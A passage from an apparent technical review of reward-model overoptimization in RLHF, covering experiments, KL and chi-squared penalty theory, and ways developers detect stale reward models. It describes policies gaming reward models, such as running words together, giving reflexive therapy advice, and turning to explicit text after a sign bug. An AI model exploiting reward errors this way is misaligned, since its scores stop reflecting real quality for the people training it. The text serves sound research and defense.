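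It can be hard to tell a biased label from a reasonable one. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, longer responses are over-represented among preferred answers in comparison datasets. Some of them may be better, and others may have won only because they looked thorough.

### Which errors fresh comparisons can correct

New comparisons work best against errors caused by changes in the policy's text, because they train the reward model on what the policy now writes. In the length example, training on comparisons between answers of 200 to 400 tokens would replace the bonus of 0.02 per token with a penalty of about 0.018, and PPO would start to shorten the answers. But a reward model with only this penalty would be wrong about answers of 50 to 150 tokens, so the problem could return once the policy wrote shorter answers again. Adding a length-squared term would solve this, provided the data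 covered both ranges. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons, which requires no new labels.

Fresh comparisons help less against selection. They can reveal which completions the old reward model overrated, but a new reward model trained on them has its own errors, and PPO then favours the completions that the new model overrates. Under simplified assumptions, Gao and colleagues find that repeated rounds of labelling do not reduce the regressional part of the loss. A larger set of comparisons can reduce it by making the scores less noisy.

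If the labels are biased, collecting more of them in the same way will reproduce the bias. Correcting it requires changing how people judge the answers, for example by giving labelers clearer instructions or more time to check facts, or by choosing labelers with more relevant expertise.

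## Experiments that measure the loss of accuracy

To find out whether a reward model has become stale, researchers need a more reliable judgment of the completions it scores. The most direct test takes pairs of completions from the current policy and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Most experiments instead track the average score and the true quality over a training run. If the score rises while quality falls, the policy is overoptimized, but this doesn't show whether the reward model has become less accurate or the policy has favoured completions that were overrated from the start.

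### Early evidence from games and summaries

Atari games have a built-in score, so true performance is easy to measure. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from their best run, froze it and trained a new game-playing agent on it from scratch. Over time, the agent's performance according to the reward model rose, while its game score collapsed. The reward model received no new human feedback during the run, so nothing corrected the faults the agent found. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the result.

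Training an agent from scratch tests a reward model more harshly than ordinary RLHF does, because the agent tries many kinds of behaviour. In RLHF, the language model starts from the SFT model and is usually penalised for moving away from it.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test on summaries in 2020. They trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, using a different β for each, so that some policies moved much further from the SFT model than others. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. A small amount of optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

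The published samples include some from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy. Summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 nats per token. The policy typically gave each token it wrote over 180 times the probability the reference policy gave it. Few developers would let a policy move so far, but the experiment is valuable because people rather than another model judged the results.

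### Two reward models from split data

Human comparisons at every stage of training are slow and expensive. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. PPO trained the policy against one of these, the training reward model. The other, the test reward model, scored the same policy's completions but had no influence on its training.

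The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave it a higher average score than the test reward model. Repeating the comparison with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, showed that larger reward models were more robust. When small policies were trained against reward models of their own size, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the results low scores.

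A gap between the two scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but similar scores are only weak evidence that it hasn't occurred, because Bai and colleagues warn that both reward models may fail in the same way. In the earlier length example, a reward model trained on either half of the data would add a bonus of about 0.02 per token, so both would give a 400-token answer similar scores that were much too high. The method mainly detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half.

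They also saw overoptimization in their policies' behaviour. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

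### The gold reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of labelers, which let them measure true quality at every point of many runs. For each pair of completions, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

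PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to increase a proxy's score, with no KL penalty. The gold reward model scored the policy's completions but did not affect training. The researchers shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This formula fitted the gold score well:

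R(d) = d × (α − β log d), where d = √(KL divergence from the starting policy)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the results. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

The formula also gives the point at which the gold score peaks. The slope of the curve is:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β

Setting the slope to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at:

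d = exp(α/β − 1)

The slope is positive before this point and negative after it, so the point is a maximum. Substituting it into the formula gives a peak gold score of β × exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value of 0 at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak. The KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak.

Suppose α is 1. The table gives the gold score for two illustrative values of β:

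| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, β = 0.40 | Gold score, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 6.4 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 | 1.03 |

With β at 0.40, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and by 200 nats the policy is worse than it was before training. Reducing β by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to about 41 nats. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

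The formula summarises the data and isn't derived from a theory. It can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. When the researchers fitted the curve to the early part of each run and extended it to larger distances, it predicted the later results reasonably well.

The experiments also covered best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n completions and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its formula is R(d) = d × (α − βd), where α and β are fitted separately for this method, and it peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

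PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it overoptimised more slowly per nat. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can look quite different. For example, one prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 completions, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring completion was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

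### Reward model size, data and policy size

In the PPO runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy became larger. Larger proxies therefore produced a higher and later peak.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score.

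Policy size had less effect than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

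√min(log M, K)

When K is smaller than log M, more comparisons help only if the policy may also move further. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. Leaving out the constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M from 2.6 to 3.6, so 300 times as much data gives about 35% more improvement. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

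The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights the reference policy's completions towards high scores. Both choose among completions that the reference policy already writes, so the experiments measure the selection of overrated completions more than errors on new kinds of text. PPO also uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the figure of 2.3 nats is not a sound basis for setting a limit for PPO.

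In all gold reward model experiments, the gold model is a language model with an added scoring head, much like the proxies, so the two may make similar mistakes. These experiments also leave out the effect of biased labels, so overoptimization measured by human judgment could be worse than the curves show.

### What overoptimized text can look like

In the open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, two 1B runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward. Both runs still ended with a higher total reward than the other 1B runs, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

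The failure was obvious from the text, because the policy had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The labelers had probably seen little or no text like this, so their comparisons did not train the reward model to score it low.

Even before PPO, the 1B reward model chose the same summary as GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of the preference data, compared with 77% for the 6.9B reward model. Part of the low win rate may therefore reflect errors the 1B model made from the start, rather than accuracy it lost as the policy changed.

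### Accuracy on the current policy's completions

A falling gold score shows that the policy got worse, but not how often the reward model misjudged the policy's text. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured this directly. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and froze it. During the policy's training, the policy wrote pairs of completions, and the researchers compared the reward model's choice in each pair with the correct one.

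The experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of PPO. DPO raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the rejected one and needs no value function. The reward model's scores determined which completion in each new pair was preferred.

One study used four artificial tasks in which a fixed rule defines the right score. In one, the policy wrote about 50 words and earned a point for each word it used from a list of 30. In another, it solved arithmetic expressions step by step and lost points for every departure from the correct working. The reward model's accuracy generally fell as training went on, especially on these two tasks. At some points it was about 50%, no better than random guessing.

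When the researchers gave the reward model new labels during training, its accuracy stayed above chance and improved on some tasks. The pairs therefore still contained differences that a reward model could learn to recognise, so the loss of accuracy is not fully explained by the policy's completions becoming more alike and harder to rank.

The policies were small, with 125 million parameters on three of the tasks and 1.3 billion on the arithmetic task. On a more realistic chat task, the updated reward model was also more accurate than the frozen one, but by a smaller margin. The fall to 50% shows that a frozen reward model can become useless, but it doesn't show that this is typical of large models trained with PPO.

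### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested frozen generative reward models, or judges, on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, then used its choices to train smaller judges. The smaller judges chose between pairs of new stories while a policy trained on those choices with DPO.

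One of these judges had 4 billion parameters and reasoned in text before choosing. After training, it agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, up from 60.0% before training. A 4-billion-parameter policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy that had learned from the untrained judge was rated 542. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a larger difference in ratings means a more predictable winner. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 302 points would mean that the gold judge preferred the policy's best version to its final one about 85% of the time.

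A judge of the same size that answered without reasoning was less accurate on the held-out pairs, but its policy reached a peak rating of 961. In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges without reasoning led to higher peaks. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge agreed with the Reddit votes only 79% of the time on human-written stories, and nobody tested whether it agreed with people on the policies' later stories. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

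Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark accuracy and results in PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark pairs may differ greatly from the current policy's completions. The reward models that did poorly in PPO still did well in best-of-n sampling, where they never scored text from a new policy.

The source of the comparisons used to train the reward model matters even before the policy changes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets of pairs and judged the final policies. The policy trained with the Qwen pairs had a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the Gemini pairs. It also scored higher on HealthBench, a test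 of medical answers (0.304 against 0.280). Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the HealthBench score. The researchers suspect that the Gemini responses taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a judge.

Some reported gains from updating a reward model aren't evidence that the frozen model lost accuracy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) updated part of a reward model during training and gave it access to the policy's hidden states. Its accuracy was 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, compared with 72.3% for the frozen reward model. But they measured accuracy on a fixed test set, where a frozen reward model's accuracy stays the same however far the policy moves. The comparison therefore shows only that their method produced a better reward model.

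### Evidence that reward models can stay accurate

Reward models often work well on text that differs from their training data. On news articles, the larger Reddit-trained reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers almost as often as labelers agreed with each other, and the smaller one agreed with them 62.4% of the time. The 6.9B reward model in the open reproduction was almost as accurate on news (68.6%) as on Reddit (68.9%).

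These results measure the effect of a change of topic. The news summaries did not come from a policy trained for a long time to raise that reward model's score, so they were less likely to contain the kinds of text it scores wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries from their trained policies, and the models agreed with labelers 62% of the time. This is well above chance, whereas agreement for ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary, had fallen to about 50% on such pairs. The policies that people preferred in their main results had evidently not reached the point where the reward model became useless.

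Bai and colleagues collected nearly all their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, so text from much smaller policies was unlike the reward model's training data. Policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved when they trained on its scores, though their training was less stable.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the reward's accuracy throughout training and found no decline. A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was based on that estimate. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, produced 25,600 answers, which were also checked against an answer key that did not affect the reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the reward would have risen above the true accuracy.

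The judge was also well calibrated on these answers. Its probabilities differed from how often the answers were right by 0.074 on average, about half the gap for a more conventional judge built on the same model (0.141). But the run was short, and each question had a definite answer. Judging whether an answer is right leaves less room for exploitation than judging which of two essays is more helpful. The experiment shows that a frozen judge can stay accurate as the policy changes, at least on a task like this.

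Lower accuracy doesn't always harm the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings have no effect on training or even help it. For example, if the reward model misranks two completions that the policy almost never writes, PPO will rarely act on the mistake. The paper proposes accuracy measures that count harmful mistakes more heavily. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

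### How to detect the problem during training

Developers can't detect overoptimization from the reward curve alone. In experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, the score from the reward model used in training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this trend continued after the gold score had begun to fall, so a developer would see a smooth, rising curve in both good and bad runs.

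The easiest independent check is a held-out reward model, which PPO never uses. Developers can train it on half of the comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, and score the same completions with both reward models throughout the run. If the score from the reward model used in PPO keeps rising while the held-out model's score levels off, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the former. A held-out model with a different base model or different training data is less likely to share those errors.

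Comparing the scores of the policy's completions with the range of scores in the comparison data also helps. If most completions score higher than nearly everything in that data, the reward model is scoring text in a range where it had few examples. This check needs no second model and would have detected the exaggerated harmlessness answers.

Measuring reward on new prompts is a weaker test. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a policy against an open reward model and also monitored the policy's reward on Arena-Hard v2, a separate set of difficult prompts. This can show whether an improvement is limited to the training prompts. But if the same reward model scores the answers to the new prompts, it may overrate those too.

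Bai and colleagues describe human comparisons of policy snapshots as the rigorous test of whether a rise in reward model score is a real improvement. A developer saves the policy at several points during training and asks labelers to compare completions from different snapshots. The developer then converts the reward model's score differences into predicted win rates and checks them against the labelers' choices. A score difference of 2 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 88% for the newer completion. If labelers prefer it only 55% of the time, most of the predicted improvement is not real.

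Pairs from a single policy snapshot measure how well the reward model ranks the completions that PPO is currently comparing. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a fall to 55% would be easy to detect. Several labelers should judge some of the same pairs. If they also agree less often than before, accuracy may have fallen because the completions are harder to tell apart, rather than because of a problem with the reward model.

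The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but the value at which quality starts to fall depends on the reward model, its data, the training algorithm and the length of the completions. The KL log is therefore more useful for choosing which snapshots to label than for setting a fixed limit. Because scores tend to change with the square root of the KL divergence, snapshots at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats are better spaced than snapshots at equal intervals. The KL divergence at which labelers find that quality peaks in one run is a reasonable first guess for another run with the same reward model and settings.

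Average response length can reveal a change in the policy before quality measures do. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a single harmful example that rewarded bare final answers. The model's responses became much shorter before its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell. That run had no learned reward model, but logging response length would reveal the same kind of change in RLHF.

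In RLHF, answers more often become too long than too short. *Rufus-Air* found that responses had grown during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Longer answers are not always worse, so developers can compare completions of similar length to separate length from quality. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their 6.7B policy's win rate against the human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%, so most of the improvement remained.

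## How far the KL penalty protects against a stale reward model

Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both used the KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to text that the reward model can score accurately. The second aim assumes that the reward model accurately scores text from a policy close to the reference policy, but staying close prevents only some scoring errors.

### What the penalty prevents

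In the sentiment-classifier task described earlier, Ziegler and colleagues report that maximising the reward without a constraint leads to incoherent continuations. The classifier had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so its score did not depend on whether the text made sense. With the KL term, nonsense receives a large penalty because the reference policy gives it a very low probability.

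A programming error in the same project showed that the KL penalty preserves fluency whether or not the reward is right. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL term still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocuous the prompt. The output was fluent throughout, and the researchers noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

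Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the benefit in *Correlated Proxies*, using a gold reward model. The SFT policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it slightly, to 16.81. They picked that coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do, so 16.81 is an optimistic figure.

### The policy that the penalised objective aims at

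For one prompt, PPO tries to maximise the average penalised reward:

Σ_y π(y | x) × [r_φ(x, y) − β × log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The solution is the policy given earlier as the best balance between score and penalty. With the rescaling written out, it is:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r_φ(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × e^(r_φ(x, y)/β)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score:

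r_φ(x, y) = β × log (π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

β × log Z(x) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_best)

The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when π equals π_best and negative otherwise, so π_best is the only maximum.

Now write the score as the correct score plus an error. The exponential splits into two factors, and a completion's probability under π_best is proportional to:

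π_ref(y | x) × e^(correct score/β) × e^(error/β)

An error common to all completions of a prompt cancels in Z(x). An error on one completion multiplies its odds against the others by e^(error/β). If the reward model scores a completion 0.5 too high, the factor depends on β as follows:

| β | Factor from an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 |
| 0.03 | about 17 million |

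Raising β shrinks the factor just as much for deserved differences in score as for undeserved ones. At β = 0.5, a completion that really is better by 0.5 also gains only a factor of 2.7.

Suppose the reference policy writes the overscored completion once in 100,000 times, and all the other completions are equally good and correctly scored. With β at 0.05, π_best writes it 18% of the time, yet the KL divergence is only 1.6 nats. The average score rises by 0.09 and the KL penalty subtracts 0.08, so the objective increases.

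Real runs stop short of this optimum, as the sentiment-classifier runs did. PPO can also reinforce a completion only after it has been sampled from the policy. At the starting rate, a completion with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 2 million samples. Incomplete training therefore gives some protection that the objective does not. Longer training removes this protection, as does a reward-model error that affects a whole class of common completions, such as long answers.

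### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty, whereas a penalty that steered the policy away from overscored text should have raised it. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which the researchers compare to early stopping.

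The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. The researchers turned the penalty off in all their other experiments. They also note that PPO's limit on the size of each update slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

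They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. The result is compatible with the large benefit reported in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares finished runs. An unpenalised run can end far past its peak even if it passed through policies as good as the penalised run's.

If the result holds generally, a developer could get the same quality by training without a penalty, saving snapshots and keeping the best one. The penalty would still be convenient, since a run that levels off near the peak is easier to manage than one that passes it quickly. But to choose β well, the developer has to know roughly where quality peaks, and can't learn that from either the score or the penalty.

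### When a limit on KL also limits the error

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make a theoretical case for the penalty. Suppose every score lies between −R and R. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy must have a penalised reward at least as high as the reference policy's average score. Its own average score can be at most 2R higher, so its penalty can be at most 2R:

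D_KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

The reward model then needs to work only for policies within this distance. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's text is ε, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant multiple of C√ε, where C is the largest factor by which any policy within the distance can raise the probability of any completion.

The argument holds only if scores are bounded. A reward model with a linear head has no built-in limit, but Song and colleagues point out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Even then, the resulting KL limit can be loose. With R = 2 and β = 0.05, the limit is 80 nats, and the summarisation runs that ended by joining words together were about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model.

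C must also be reasonably small, which a limit on KL does not ensure. A policy that writes one completion half the time can have a KL of 6 nats from the reference policy while making that completion about 325,000 times as probable as the reference does. Song and colleagues concede that errors can grow exponentially in this way, and they add a separate assumption that C is small, which provides most of the theorem's protection.

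Their experiment gives more practical support. DPO normally restrains the policy only on completions in a fixed dataset, but they added a KL penalty on completions the policy itself generated. For a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. Because the penalised policy also stayed closer to the reference model, the gain may again have come from moving less far.

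### Heavy-tailed errors

If scores have no limit, a policy's average score can be badly wrong even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is tiny. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

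The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the scoring error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for any t above 1. A new policy raises that probability to 1/t and leaves everything else in proportion:

| t | Chance of an error above t, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
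| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

In the last row, 999 of every 1,000 completions come from the reference policy's ordinary output, so average quality barely changes. The penalty at β = 0.05 is less than 0.001.

This proves that such policies exist, but PPO may not find them, because it would have to sample completions that occur once in a billion times and many other policies also achieve high reward. Capping the scores rules out the extreme case.

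Kwa and colleagues used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With β at 0.05, the penalty would be 0.67, much larger than the gain. The penalty therefore works as intended against this kind of gibberish, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

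Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as β falls if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. This contradicts the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on quality, and give an example in which the guarantee fails for this reason. In the example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad completions exactly right, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of completions within one standard deviation of average. Although the noise averages zero at every level of quality, nearly all completions with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large errors, because noise with this spread produces such scores more often than true quality does.

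### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a completion that has become 22,000 times as probable counts for only 10. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the policy's samples − 1

The bound from Tang and colleagues multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient equals √(1 + χ²) when the training data comes from the reference policy and the prompts are the same. An average of ratios is never less than e raised to the average of their logarithms, so 1 + χ² is at least e^KL and the coefficient is at least e^(KL/2). At a KL of 6 nats, the coefficient is at least 20 and can be far higher.

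*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. If scores span a range of R, the best policy under KL alone can raise a completion's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). The added term lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11. The paper uses the combined penalty in a modified version of DPO and proves that, with enough comparisons, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well.

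The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. It therefore covers errors from too little data, but not the earlier example in which the reward model could learn only a fixed bonus per token. The right β also depends on quantities that a developer does not know.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a different assumption, that the score and the true reward have a correlation c on the reference policy's text. Measuring each gain in standard deviations, they prove:

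true gain ≥ (1/c) × [score gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

This result allows for a reward model that can't represent the true reward, but it guarantees an improvement only for small changes to the policy. Suppose c is 0.8. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, χ² is at least 1.7, so the score must rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. At 6 nats, χ² is at least 402 and the required rise is at least 12 standard deviations. Many policies at that distance may still be better than the reference policy, but this theorem does not show it.

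In their RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. The standard deviation across five random seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL. The difference in reward is small compared with that noise, so the steadier results are the better argument for chi-squared. Using a penalty at all mattered far more than the choice of penalty. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate for long completions, because a few samples with enormous ratios can dominate the average.

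### Clipped penalties and conservative training

Some developers instead weaken the penalty at large distances by clipping the log-ratio to between −τ and τ. This makes training steadier because a few extreme samples no longer dominate the estimated penalty. Tang and colleagues analyse the resulting bias, which remains however many samples the developer collects because clipping changes the objective itself.

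The clipping threshold τ can be set by a rule based on the number of samples. At 95% confidence and with one completion per prompt, the rule clips the largest 19% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and about 2% for 100,000. It balances noise against bias in measuring the objective and is not designed to prevent overoptimization.

Clipping limits the penalty where a stale reward model makes it most necessary. With τ = 10 and β = 0.05, neither the penalty nor the bonus on any completion can exceed 0.5. A completion overscored by more than 1 therefore gets a higher penalised reward than equally good alternatives, however improbable it was under the reference policy.

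Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying close to the reference policy can make the problem worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further against three small reward models. They measured the damage by adding up the periods when reward exceeded accuracy on mathematics problems, with both taken relative to their starting values. The total rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

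Three settings of β on one pair of models are weak evidence. β also changed the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate its effect in the first. The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, but entropy was almost identical in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and in the appendix's derivation it rises with β. The result is a reason to test high values of β instead of assuming they are safe, but not a reason to prefer low ones.

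### Why KL is a poor measure of distance from the training data

Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without affecting either score. A small, well-targeted change can also alter the policy's behaviour substantially while raising the KL divergence only slightly.

Suppose each completion has ten places where "do not" and "don't" are equally good, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. A policy that always writes "don't" has a KL divergence of 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats. This change is harmless if the reward model is equally accurate on both forms. Another policy is unchanged except that 5% of the time, up from 1 in 10,000, it writes a kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly. Its KL divergence is 0.26 nats, so the penalty on the harmless change is 26 times as large.

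The chi-squared divergence is also larger for the contractions (1,023) than for the overscored answers (about 25). Both measures are computed only from the two policies, so they don't reflect what the reward model has learned.

The reference policy is also only a rough substitute for the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons that included summaries by human authors and later policies, so the KL term penalises the policy for moving towards those summaries even though the reward model was trained on similar text. The reference policy can also give a fairly high probability to a kind of completion that labelers rarely compared, and the policy can then write more of it with little penalty.

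The logged KL divergence is an average over prompts. A value of 2 nats could mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 100 nats on 2% of prompts and no change on the rest. Logging the largest per-prompt values would distinguish these cases and show which completions to check first.

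## Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct way to correct a stale reward model is to ask people about the text that the policy writes now. One round works as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two or more completions for each prompt in a new set.
2. Labelers choose the best completion of each prompt.
3. Developers train a new reward model, usually on these comparisons together with all the earlier ones.
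4. They freeze the new reward model and run PPO against it.

The resulting policy generates the completions for the next round. The reward model's scores can still become less reliable as the policy changes during each PPO run, but each run starts with a reward model trained on recent text.

### What developers decide in each round

Developers first have to decide which comparisons to keep. The new ones cover what the policy writes now, but the policy may return to the kind of text that the old ones cover. Keeping both helps only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit both. The reward model in the earlier length example can only add or subtract a fixed amount of reward per token, so if it trains on the short and long answers with equal weight, it learns a penalty of about 0.006 per token and ranks all the short answers in the wrong order.

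Each new round of PPO can start from the previous round's policy or from the SFT model. The first option saves computation but keeps any undesirable behaviour the policy learned from the old reward model, while restarting from the SFT model removes that behaviour along with the improvements.

The choice of reference policy determines how long an old error lasts. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are the reward models of two rounds. If the SFT model is the reference in both, the best policy in the second round is proportional to π_ref × e^(r₂/β), and r₁ has no effect on it. If developers instead use the first round's policy as the new reference, and both rounds reach their optimum, the result is:

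π₂ ∝ π₁ × e^(r₂/β) ∝ π_ref × e^((r₁ + r₂)/β)

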